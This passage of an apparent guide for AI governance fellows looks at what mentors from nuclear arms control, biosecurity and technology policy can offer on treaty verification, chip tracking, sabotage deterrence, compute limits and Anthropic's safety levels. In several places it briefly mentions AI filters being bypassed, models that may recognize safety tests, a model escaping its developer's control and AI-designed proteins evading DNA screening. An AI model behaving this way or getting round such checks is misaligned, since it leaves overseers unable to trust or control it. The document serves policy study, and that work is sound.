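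- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

A full version of any one layer could verify compliance on its own, and several together would cover each other's gaps. The three that rely on people could start with little preparation, though how well they would work is unclear. Cheats could probably get around the three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. Arms control mentors can help most with the layers closest to ready, because many of them know a lot about interviews, declarations and intelligence tips. They can't do much about chip design.

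A well-drafted limit also forces cheaters to tell detailed lies. States under nuclear safeguards must report how much material they hold and where, so a false report has to be consistent with many other records. Syria, for example, said it had bought large quantities of barite to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed a different use. Syria also stopped the deliveries after the destruction of a building that the IAEA later judged was very likely a secret reactor. A fellow could require developers to declare the dates, site, chip count and power use of each large training run, because those figures have to agree with each other and with the electricity bill.

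Rivals seldom accept strict inspections at the start. The Soviet Union refused them during the talks for the first arms limitation agreements because it feared spying, so those agreements relied on satellites to check compliance. Inspections began with the INF Treaty and spread to long-range missiles under START. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research and experimental reactors. Baker concludes that AI verification should also begin with a limited system that can grow when the political will appears. Fujimoto and Benz suspect it is too early for AI arms control and favor confidence-building measures, which make each side's activities more visible without limiting them. Either approach gives officials something to discuss before they trust each other. New START expired in February 2026, so mentors who worked on it can pass on experience that their successors may not get.

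Some treaty provisions have little to do with verification. New START required the two sides to share data from missile flight tests. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief US negotiator, later wrote that the data wasn't needed to confirm compliance, but that some senators were determined to keep the requirement because it had been central to START. A fellow who copies a provision should ask what it was for, and sometimes only someone who was close to the talks will know.

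Mentors can also explain how inspections failed. The IAEA's standard agreements from the 1970s covered only the facilities that states declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons program, partly in buildings next to its declared facilities, and came close to building a bomb before its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War exposed the program. Negotiators had assumed that intelligence agencies would find secret plants and that few states could build a whole fuel cycle themselves. The agency's members agreed on stronger powers in the 1990s, but each state had to accept them separately, and many still haven't. A mentor can ask which assumption in a fellow's draft is likely to fail first, and whether the parties could fix the resulting problem without a new treaty.

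There are reasons to discount Baker's optimism somewhat. The strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures, but very few states are known to have tried to cheat under them. The study also covers only training that uses large numbers of specialized chips. Finally, Baker did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI, which a treaty on AI training would affect.

### How researchers use nuclear history

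The 43 works that Hatz reviews fall into four problem areas:

- the early development of a transformative technology and the first attempts to control it
- international security risks and strategy
- international institutions and agreements
- domestic safety regulation

Each area calls for a different kind of mentor. A START negotiator knows about agreements, a former Pentagon strategist knows about deterrence, and someone who regulated nuclear power plants knows about domestic safety. A recruiter looking for "arms control" could easily miss the regulators. They have worked under rules that require operators to show that their risks stay below a set level, and several of the works recommend something similar for AI developers. Almost nobody who made nuclear policy in the 1940s is still alive, so mentors, like fellows, depend on books for that period.

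The works list the differences that critics of the comparison usually raise, such as AI's many civilian uses, its digital form and its private developers. They add that governments don't agree about the risks of AI the way they did about the risks of the bomb after Hiroshima.

Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can still supply vocabulary, warnings and bolder ideas, even where nobody can copy the institutions. This suggests asking whether a mentor's nuclear comparison offers a word, a warning or a template. A template needs the full analogy check, while a word usually needs only a definition.

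### An IAEA for AI

Baker makes a good case for copying the IAEA's inspections. States with sensitive centrifuge designs let inspectors work near them, with precautions, and nearly all states disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are. Baker roughly calculates that inspecting the data centers used for the largest AI projects would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards or less. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022. States with nuclear weapons also volunteered to accept safeguards on their own commercial reactors, which eased fears that inspections would disadvantage other states' industries. The United States could make a similar offer for some of its data centers.

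In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that proposals for such an agency are fundamentally flawed. They say states accepted nuclear inspections because a visit to a power plant reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces, but inspecting an AI model could reveal its algorithms, its training data and how the military uses it. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses look alike and occur almost everywhere, and where an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would expose too many other secrets.

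The two sides disagree mostly about what an inspector has to see. Baker wants inspectors to count chips and check records of what the chips did, preferably without seeing the model. Vaynman and Volpe are more concerned with what a model is for. Inspectors might be able to verify a rule such as "no training run above this size without a safety test" if engineers can build the methods that Baker and colleagues describe, but they probably can't verify one such as "no military use of this model". Most of those methods don't exist yet, so for now Vaynman and Volpe have the stronger argument.

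They suggest making military AI easier to recognize instead. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, they kept the missiles in hardened underground silos and the space rockets above ground, so an observer could tell them apart. Leading states and companies could similarly agree to run military AI on separate hardware or mark it. But that would do little about a civilian model that escapes its developer's control, which worries many people in AI governance at least as much as AI weapons do.

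A fellow who wants to use the IAEA as a model should say which of its functions to copy. "An IAEA for AI" could mean almost anything, but a mentor can criticize the details of a proposal such as "Inspectors count the chips at declared data centers every month."

### Chips as fissile material

Nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium because getting weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb. People who want to control AI through hardware hope that tracking advanced chips can work the same way. Chips are physical objects, unlike algorithms and data, and Baker notes that their supply chain is much more concentrated than the nuclear one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips rather than data centers. It separates three goals: knowing where the chips are, checking that they aren't running a large training run,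 and checking that the results of model tests are genuine. A former safeguards inspector could help a great deal with the first goal but much less with the other two.

The comparison between inspecting for uranium enrichment and inspecting for AI chips fails when someone hides the chips. Enriching uranium releases tiny particles, which inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth. Chips leave no such trace, so inspectors would have to rely on clues such as purchase records, power demand and tips from informants.

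The nuclear analogy also fails once training ends. An inspector can notice that stolen plutonium is missing, but a thief can copy a model and leave the original on the owner's computers. Hatz reports that Girish Sastry and colleagues, who favor controls on computing hardware, acknowledge that releasing a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine those controls.

Chip controls can also fall short while they are in force. Vaynman and Volpe note that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek kept developing competitive models despite US export restrictions. The restrictions may still have had an effect, because nobody knows what those companies would have built with more chips. Chip controls seem most useful for delaying or detecting large projects before they finish, and a fellow should not rely on them after that.

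### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have adapted mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed. They call their version mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals might secretly degrade its training runs or, at the extreme, attack its data centers.

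MAIM needs no treaty and very little trust. Its defenders also argue that it mostly describes what states already do. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI projects, and military cyber commands need little excuse to prepare attacks on its data centers. The alternative, an unrestrained race, may not be safer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) criticizes MAIM but accepts that such a race also raises the risk of escalation.

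Nuclear strategists have found several weaknesses in the idea of deterring rival AI projects by threatening sabotage. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in Kreps and colleagues, explains that nuclear threats work partly because the weapons are so destructive that even a small chance of their use is frightening. Sabotage is a weaker threat. An operation small enough to hide may do little damage, while crippling the whole American AI industry would take a large attack that could start a war. Threats of retaliation also do little to deter an attacker who expects to stay hidden. And a state that is losing the AI race may be glad to see both sides' projects damaged.

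Timing is another problem, because a rival must know how close a project is to decide whether to strike. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than MAIM's supporters admit. *Against racing to AGI* adds that MAIM works only if leaders already believe in it, and that better hardware and algorithms will probably make it temporary. The last point seems right, since a project that needs fewer chips is harder to find and to hit.

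In the same collection as Mueller, the political scientist James Fearon questions whether states would need to strike at all. He argues that a country with well-protected nuclear weapons could still deter an invasion by a rival with artificial general intelligence, so losing the race would be less disastrous than many people fear. Mueller agrees that much depends on whether leaders believe this. A government that wrongly expects to lose everything may still attack.

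Two other proposals are meant to make sabotage less tempting. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to withstand an attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds mutual restraint and assurances. Both proposals conflict with MAIM in one important respect, because MAIM depends on each side's projects staying vulnerable. A fellow who recommends both hardening data centers and leaving them exposed needs to explain which to harden, which to leave exposed, and why.

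These critiques are not fully independent of each other. Mueller and Mazarr wrote the earliest one with a RAND colleague (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*). In total, Mueller wrote or co-wrote three of them and Mazarr two. Their arguments may still be correct, but a fellow shouldn't count them as independent opinions.

Gentzel, the nuclear grantmaker who mentors at MATS, asks fellows how to improve on both MAIM and the rideout strategy, which is a better assignment than defending either one. A mentor with crisis experience can also ask what the other side would do immediately after a successful sabotage, a question that strategy papers often skip.

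### The arms race

People in arms control often describe competition over AI as an arms race, and the idea explains some real dangers. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety. Thinking about races also helped produce two results that are not obvious. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues that combines arms races with patent races. In it, spending on safety can increase risk because developers then deploy immature systems sooner, and closely matched competitors are especially dangerous.

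However, most of the researchers Hatz reviews agree that competition over AI as a whole is not an arms race, although there may be one in military AI. A commentary in Lawfare objects that AI competition, unlike a race, has no finish line. Calling it a race can also lead people to accept a policy without examining the argument for it. Lobbyists told US lawmakers that the race with China required a 10-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, even though many state rules have nothing to do with China.

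People who accept the image of a race disagree about what follows from it. Brundage thinks speed is dangerous in itself. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, thinks the greater danger is a long period in which nobody knows what rivals can do, so faster and more open progress might be more stable. A mentor who advises slowing the race is taking a side in this dispute.

Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre count five separate AI races between the United States and China alone. When a mentor writes "arms race" in the margin of a draft, the fellow should ask who is competing, for what, and what would count as winning. "Both navies want autonomous submarines first" answers those questions, and a negotiator would know how to start talks about it. If nobody can say what winning would mean, "competition" is a better word.

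Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell the military power of advanced AI, because a frightened rival may act on the claim. Fellows who write for officials should remember this risk when they want a dramatic first sentence.

### Lessons from the 1940s

In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. It would have given an international body control of the raw materials for nuclear weapons and a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work, but the Soviet Union rejected it. In Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They contrast the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

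The lesson for AI is that rivals won't accept a plan that preserves one country's lead. Fellows can test a proposal by swapping the names of the countries in it and asking whether Washington would sign the result. Vaynman and Volpe's alternative to an IAEA-style agency might well fail this test, because they want a "cartel" of leading states and companies to set stricter terms for outsiders.

Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe draw a more hopeful lesson. They stress that, for a few years, powerful people seriously discussed giving up a monopoly on the bomb, an idea that would normally have seemed naive. A shock can make ambitious proposals politically possible for a short time, so it helps to have a good draft ready. They also attribute the plan's failure to several causes, including Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. A mentor who says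 the plan failed because it was unfair may be right, but this is one case with at least four plausible causes.

Secrecy about the bomb worked poorly. Before the war, the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to keep fission research quiet. Katja Grace finds that his effort had limited or ambiguous success, although it probably made physicists more aware of how others might use their work. Soviet spies later got through the strict security of the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the bomb. Toby Ord concludes that AI developers shouldn't put off safety work until just before they build a very powerful system, because key ideas would leak even with security like the project's, and rivals would be too close behind to leave much time.

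Zaidi and Dafoe add that secrecy can worsen an organization's decisions and damage the trust that cooperation requires. Mentors who spent their careers with security clearances may favor secrecy out of habit. They are sometimes right, since some technical details are information hazards. But a fellow should ask how long the secret is likely to last and whose advice it would exclude.

### A compute limit, worked through

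Suppose a fellow proposes this treaty clause: "No party may train an AI model with more than 10^26 operations unless an international panel has approved its safety tests." A mentor who used to work with the IAEA's 8 kg threshold for plutonium will probably like it, because it sets a numerical limit that inspectors could in principle check from chip counts, power use and dates. The mentor would be right to prefer a numerical limit, since a ban on "dangerous" models would leave the parties arguing about every case.

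The mentor should then ask how the fellow chose the number. The IAEA began with a harm, one nuclear bomb, and worked back to the amount of material needed to make it, whereas the fellow has only picked a round number. Baker and colleagues warn that a rule can be checkable and still miss its purpose, so the fellow and the technical supervisor need to name the dangerous ability first and then estimate how much training compute it takes to produce it.

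Even a good estimate goes out of date quickly. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If that continues, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take far fewer later:

After one year: 10^26 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25

After two years: 10^26 ÷ 36 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24

The table converts this into numbers of chips, assuming that training lasts 90 days and each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Newer chips are faster, so fewer would be needed.

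| Time | Operations for the same ability | Chips needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 | About 32,000 |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10^25 | About 5,400 |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | About 900 |

By the second year, the project no longer needs the thousands of chips for which Baker and colleagues designed their six verification layers. Lowering the limit to keep up with the danger therefore makes it harder to verify and brings more developers under it. The nuclear figure never posed this problem, although critics say a state could make a bomb with between an eighth and a half of the IAEA's amounts. An AI limit that was exactly right when signed would be eight times too high after about 14 months.

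The fellow's number may be too high already. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on December 4, 2026, in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The clause would have missed all of those. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. A former inspector should find that especially interesting, because it suggests that outsiders can't reliably work out the figure by themselves and that the treaty needs declarations someone can check. (Kaplan's own figures come from a company that the treaty would regulate.)

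The sixfold rate is an estimate too. If efficiency only tripled each year, the same model would still take 1.1 × 10^25 operations after two years, about a ninth of the original amount. The parties can't know the rate in advance, so they need a way to correct the limit. The mentor and fellow might change the clause as follows:

- The limit starts below the smallest training run known to have produced a model with the dangerous ability.
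- It falls by 14% a month, which is roughly sixfold a year, unless the panel sets another rate.
- Every six months the panel compares it with developers' declared training runs and the results of safety tests.
- A model that fails the tests needs approval however little compute it took.

The last item matters most because it still applies when the efficiency estimate is wrong. But it relies on tests that a model may recognize, so the compute limit is still useful as a first filter that is easy to apply.

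The technical supervisor should choose the numerical limits, and the mentor can help decide who may change them. Baker found that the IAEA could adopt some improvements by majority vote, while those that needed ratification by national legislatures took years longer. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a new limit that takes two years to ratify will be 36 times too high on the day it takes effect.

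## Learning from biosecurity mentors

Biosecurity mentors have spent their careers on hazards that can replicate themselves, in a science that people mostly use for good. In those respects, their field is closer to AI than nuclear arms control is. They are useful for designing reviews of risky research and working out who is capable of causing harm. Their habits of listing dangerous items, relying on physical containment and keeping information secret apply less well to AI.

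### Reviewing research and screening orders

The 2014 US policy on dual-use research covered 15 named pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experiment. Any researcher whose project involved at least one of each had to tell a review committee at their institution. The committee weighed the benefits against the risks and agreed on precautions with the agency funding the work.

If a fellow wants AI companies to review risky experiments the way biosecurity committees do, a mentor who has sat on one can ask who has to report a project, who can stop it and how long the researchers will wait. Many scientists resent this kind of oversight, and one who thinks a rule is pointless may describe a project so that it falls just outside the rule. A mentor who has dealt with such researchers can read a draft rule and predict how a clever one would get around it.

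However, the policy relied on research grants for its power, and AI companies mostly don't need those. The rules have also been slow to change. In May 2025 an executive order gave officials 120 days to replace the policy's successor. Sixteen months later, Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, still described gaps in the federal rules for risky research.

Many DNA synthesis firms, which make genetic material to order, screen both the order and the customer. Software compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms, and staff check that the customer has a plausible reason to want it. Someone with scientific training reviews any match. An industry group has done this voluntarily since 2009. Firms that screen bear the cost and risk losing orders to firms that don't. Gounder also counts DNA screening among the gaps in US rules.

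AI developers now make similar decisions about customers. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), trusted users can get exemptions from the filters that block dangerous requests, so someone has to decide whom to trust. People who have screened DNA orders for years know which explanations usually check out, but they know much less about any dangerous customers they approved, because nobody told them about those mistakes.

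Preparedness exercises test whether the people named in a plan know what to do. In 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise about a flu pandemic, and participants were unsure which agency was in charge. Covid-19 arrived a few months later and caused much the same confusion. A mentor who has run exercises can test a fellow's plan for an AI incident in an afternoon by asking who calls whom and with what authority. The mentor can also warn that an exercise usually produces a list of problems but no budget to fix them.

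### Separating intent, skill and access

Biosecurity analysts ask whether a possible attacker wants to do harm, has the skill and can get the materials. A fellow who writes "AI lets anyone build a bioweapon" has skipped all three questions. The table shows skill and access to materials for three kinds of attacker, assuming that each wants to do harm.

| Attacker | What they lack | What AI might add | What policy can do |
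|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | Skill and materials | Explanations and troubleshooting | Filter models, screen orders |
| Trained scientist | Knowledge of neighboring fields | Speed, and help outside their specialty | Check customers, oversee laboratories |
| State program | Little except time | Speed | Deter it, and gather intelligence |

The third column draws partly on *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that distinguishes what novices, experts in adjacent fields and specialists gain from AI. The last column partly follows a policy analysis covered in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026). According to that analysis, cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but governments mostly have to deter state programs.

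In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used its model Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons, according to Gounder. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official responsible for biological defense, reviewed the report before its release. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, he called the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. These users already had scientific training, so rules designed to stop novices would not have addressed these cases. Their intent is harder to judge, because legitimate researchers ask many of the same questions.

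### Biosafety levels and AI Safety Levels

Laboratories that handle microbes use four biosafety levels. Each is a set of precautions covering working practices, safety equipment and building features, from an open bench at level 1 to a sealed laboratory at level 4. Staff choose a level after assessing both the organism and what they plan to do with it, so the same organism can require different levels in different experiments.

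Anthropic borrowed the idea for its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) from laboratory biosafety levels in September 2023. At first, an ASL described both a model and the safeguards around it. In October 2024 the company narrowed the term to the safeguards and set separate capability thresholds for when to strengthen them, which brought the scheme closer to biosafety levels.

After that, the scheme moved away from levels. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below, because it had found that dangerous capabilities don't come in neat groups. In May 2025 it activated ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic science education develop weapons.

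A complete rewrite followed in February 2026. Anthropic now uses ASLs only to describe the protections on its existing models. For future ones, it found a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" and prefers to set out what a developer should have to argue about risk. The policy still has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

- a model that significantly helps people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use known types of weapon
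- a model that lets a well-funded team design a new weapon without one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise need

Anthropic has also separated what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concluded that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. That seems right, but outsiders can check whether a listed control is in place much more easily than whether an argument is strong, and Anthropic acknowledges that people may disagree about what counts as a good argument. GovAI notes that 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks and that laws in California, New York and the EU build on them, so the choice affects more than one company.

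One of the policy's thresholds, for AI research that doubles the pace of AI progress, has no equivalent in a laboratory. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic determined, based on its expectations for future models, that it had met this threshold. A biosafety officer assesses an existing organism and seldom has to consider how quickly it will help to create the next one.

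Biosafety levels are also designed for organisms that stay inside the laboratory, whereas an AI company sells access to its model, so ASL-3 has to deal with misuse by customers as well as theft. US laboratories share a government manual, while Anthropic writes its own policy, with some outside review. A mentor from biosafety can help a fellow most by asking who inspects, how often and what happens after a failure.

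### What happened at Asilomar

In July 1974 a group of leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following February, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them. The most dangerous experiments would have to wait. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them later as evidence of safety built up.

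The meeting dealt with laboratory accidents and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, so it offers no precedent for handling deliberate misuse. People outside science had little say in it.

Public funders could enforce the result of Asilomar, which people often cite as proof that scientists can restrain themselves. The participants competed with each other for discoveries, but most worked at universities and depended on the same few funders. Paul Berg, who led the organizers, wrote in 2008 that scientists in public institutions had been able to speak freely, while many now worked for companies that put commercial considerations first.

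Like the Asilomar scientists, AI companies know their technology best and worry about harm before it happens, but their incentives are very different. Anthropic explains its 2026 rewrite partly by arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now promises to delay its work if it has clear evidence of a lead, or if it needs time to match rivals who all have strong safety measures. The biologists' problem was easier because almost everyone who could do the experiments observed the pause.

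Companies sometimes hold back on their own. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company set the terms itself and can end the pause at any time. Its chief executive announced the pause in an essay that also proposes principles for legislation (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*), which suggests that even the company doesn't think voluntary steps are enough. A fellow who wants an "Asilomar for AI" should name who would fill the funders' role.

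### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined, then secretly expanded a weapons program that came to employ tens of thousands of people. Russia admitted this only in 1992. Countries negotiated an inspection protocol for years until the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

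Verification took 21 years to return to the agenda. In 2022 the treaty's members created a working group, whose ninth session ended in August 2026. By then, the delegates dealing with verification were deciding what future discussions of it might cover. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed on most of the group's text but had only five working days left, all in December. The Italian ambassador, who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the process risked "imploding" without a deal. Some individual delegates had begun to wonder whether the work would be better done under another treaty. The next review conference is due in 2027.

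CBW Events also points to the underlying success that biological weapons never became as widespread as many people had feared. The treaty probably deserves some credit, but many governments also doubted that the weapons were useful in war, and the United States had given up its own before the treaty existed. Governments and companies want advanced AI for many reasons, so an AI ban without inspections would probably hold less well.

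A mentor who took part in these talks can explain which states objected to inspections and why. Some of the objections were about protecting commercial secrets, which also worries AI companies. Recruiters looking beyond the usual American and British names could start with the credits of the International Science Council's *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025), which include scientists from Egypt, Turkey, the Philippines and Uganda.

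### Lists and containers

Lists work fairly well for pathogens, because only a limited number can cause great harm and experts add new ones slowly. A general AI model has no fixed list of uses. If a fellow wrote a rule naming 50 requests a model must refuse, a user would soon think of a harmful request it left out. The model may also do things its developer didn't expect. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) note in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* how hard it is to put up guardrails without knowing how some AI systems will act.

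Some biosecurity specialists are themselves moving beyond lists. Gary Abel, who has mentored fellows at MATS, SPAR and ERA, leads research on function-based screening, which looks at what a DNA sequence would do as well as which known organism it resembles. A fellow can do something similar by naming the harm to prevent and the people likely to cause it. A short list is still useful as a minimum because it gives a filter something definite to block, but someone has to be responsible for updating it.

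The belief that a hazard is contained also needs checking. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The company had the filters, but contractors reached the models by a route that bypassed them. A good biosafety officer might have caught this by asking for a list of every way to access the models, including those for staff and contractors.

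Biosecurity experience is a poor guide once a model has escaped. An outbreak can die out on its own, as swine flu did in 1976, but copies of a model remain usable for as long as anyone keeps them. Some developers therefore measure only the risk that a new model adds to what people can already get. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which the developer Reflection tested whether its model Beam would help a novice plan a biological attack more than an existing model, Kimi K3, does. This approach fits a world where other capable models are already available, though people used to containing pathogens may find it defeatist.

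### When to keep quiet

An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. Biosecurity specialists learn to take such risks seriously because a method can't be made secret again once it is published. In AI governance, the same caution can do harm. Suppose a mentor tells a fellow not to write that a company's safety tests are weak, because it might encourage attackers. Attackers can find this out by trying the model, but legislators are much less likely to discover it and can't fix the problem unless someone tells them about it.

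Even biosecurity experts disagree about what to publish. In December 2011 a US advisory board recommended that two journals leave out key details of experiments on bird flu, and many scientists objected. The board reviewed revised papers in March 2012 and changed its mind, unanimously on one and by 12 votes to 6 on the other. Specialists sometimes choose to discuss a risk openly. Sebastian Oehm, another biosecurity mentor at MATS, was one of 38 scientists who publicly warned about mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. Nobody could build such organisms yet, and the researchers who might have tried needed to hear the warning.

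Some findings about AI do call for restraint. In October 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI-designed proteins could get past the software that screens DNA orders. They had first worked privately with the software's maintainers to close most of the gap before the paper came out. They published the general finding and gave the most sensitive data only to people vetted by an outside organization.

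A newcomer can usually tell the cases apart by asking:

- Does the detail help someone do harm, or only show that harm is possible?
- Could that person easily find it anyway?
- Can someone fix the problem first, and have they heard about it?
- Does the argument still work without the detail?

| Finding | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|
| A company's filters were off for months and are now on | Publish it |
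| A trial measured whether AI helps novices | Publish the design and results after outside review |
| A certain trick still gets past a model's filters | Tell the developer, and publish the general lesson after a fix |
| A screening program misses certain sequences | Give the details only to those who can fix it |

If a mentor says "don't write about that," the fellow can ask which sentence causes the problem. If the mentor can point to one, the fellow should take it out and tell readers that something was removed. Anthropic now has to disclose, in general terms, when it has removed material from a public risk report. If the mentor objects to the whole subject, the fellow should get a second opinion before dropping it. When the fellow is unsure, asking one person privately is safer than putting the detail in a shared document.

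### Testing the belief in hands-on skill

Many biosecurity specialists believe that would-be attackers' lack of hands-on skill protects the public better than their lack of information. They argue that a novice can read a method and still fail to carry it out in the lab. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested how much AI changes this.

The largest laboratory trial gave some support to the specialists. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. For eight weeks, the participants worked without human help on five tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it, a difference that could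 easily be due to chance.

However, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group to finish. So few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked.

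The trial had other limits. The models were from mid-2025 and ran without their usual safety filters. Participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials. The funders had no authority over the design, but they included the Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies set up.

AI helped novices a great deal on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, some for up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Models working alone often did better than novices using AI. The participants knew whether they had AI, a few found some of the questions online, and the tasks involved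 no hands-on lab work.

A lack of hands-on skill may explain less of the gap between the two trials than it seems to. On one task, 56 people with AI appeared to have chosen the right materials, but only 12 of them (21%) finished. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, later went through the participants' notebooks and found that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked. Of those 29, 41% succeeded. The AI models had often given bad advice, and newer models avoid several of the same mistakes. Some of the people with bad plans might have failed at the bench even with good ones, though.

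Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard to learn without a teacher, yet 55.3% of the participants without AI managed it. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that people can learn basic laboratory techniques in days or weeks, while the judgment to solve unfamiliar problems takes years, and that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) similarly warns that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security.

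These critics are less independent of each other than they look. Jia and colleagues work at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit whose staff also contributed to the computer-based trial and to the new analysis of the laboratory trial. RAND, which published Brent and McKelvey's paper, also contributed to that analysis. The counts from the notebooks are good evidence, but the broader claim that inexperience offers little protection still rests partly on judgment.

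Other trials don't settle the question. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares human studies since 2023, several of them very small. A 2024 trial with 30 experts found no significant benefit from AI, while a later trial of Claude Opus 4 found a 2.53-fold improvement. The studies differ too much in design to show a clear trend. Reflection's trial of Beam covered planning for a single pathogen, and its result was not statistically significant. The company has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

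A mentor who said in 2025 that AI barely helped novices with laboratory work was roughly right about that year's models. The same claim about the models of late 2026 is a guess until someone repeats the laboratory trial with them. A fellow who hears it should ask which skill the mentor means, how long a beginner takes to learn it, which models the evidence covers, and who the likely attacker is. The last question matters because none of these laboratory results concern trained scientists, who were the people in Anthropic's five cases.

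## Learning from technology policy mentors

Many of the offices, statutes and companies familiar to technology policy mentors now deal with AI directly, so the mentors' craft knowledge usually applies with little adjustment. A former Senate aide, for example, can often name the committee that would handle a fellow's proposal. Mentors' instincts about danger and timing are less reliable because they formed most of them in the internet era, when a product did serious harm only after millions of people had used it. An AI model can do harm before anyone outside the company has used it.

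### Six backgrounds under one label

"Technology policy" covers several quite different jobs, so a recruiter should ask for one of them by name.

| Background | What they can teach | Where habit may mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative staff | Turning an idea into statutory text, and finding sponsors | Dropping an idea because it can't pass this year |
| Regulators | Writing a rule and answering comments on it | Assuming that every rule takes years |
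| Privacy and platform specialists | How companies respond to vague duties | Looking only for harm to users |
| Cybersecurity officials | Reporting incidents and sharing warnings | Expecting that someone can patch every flaw |
| Export control administrators | Checking what happens after a license is granted | Thinking of AI as goods that cross a border |
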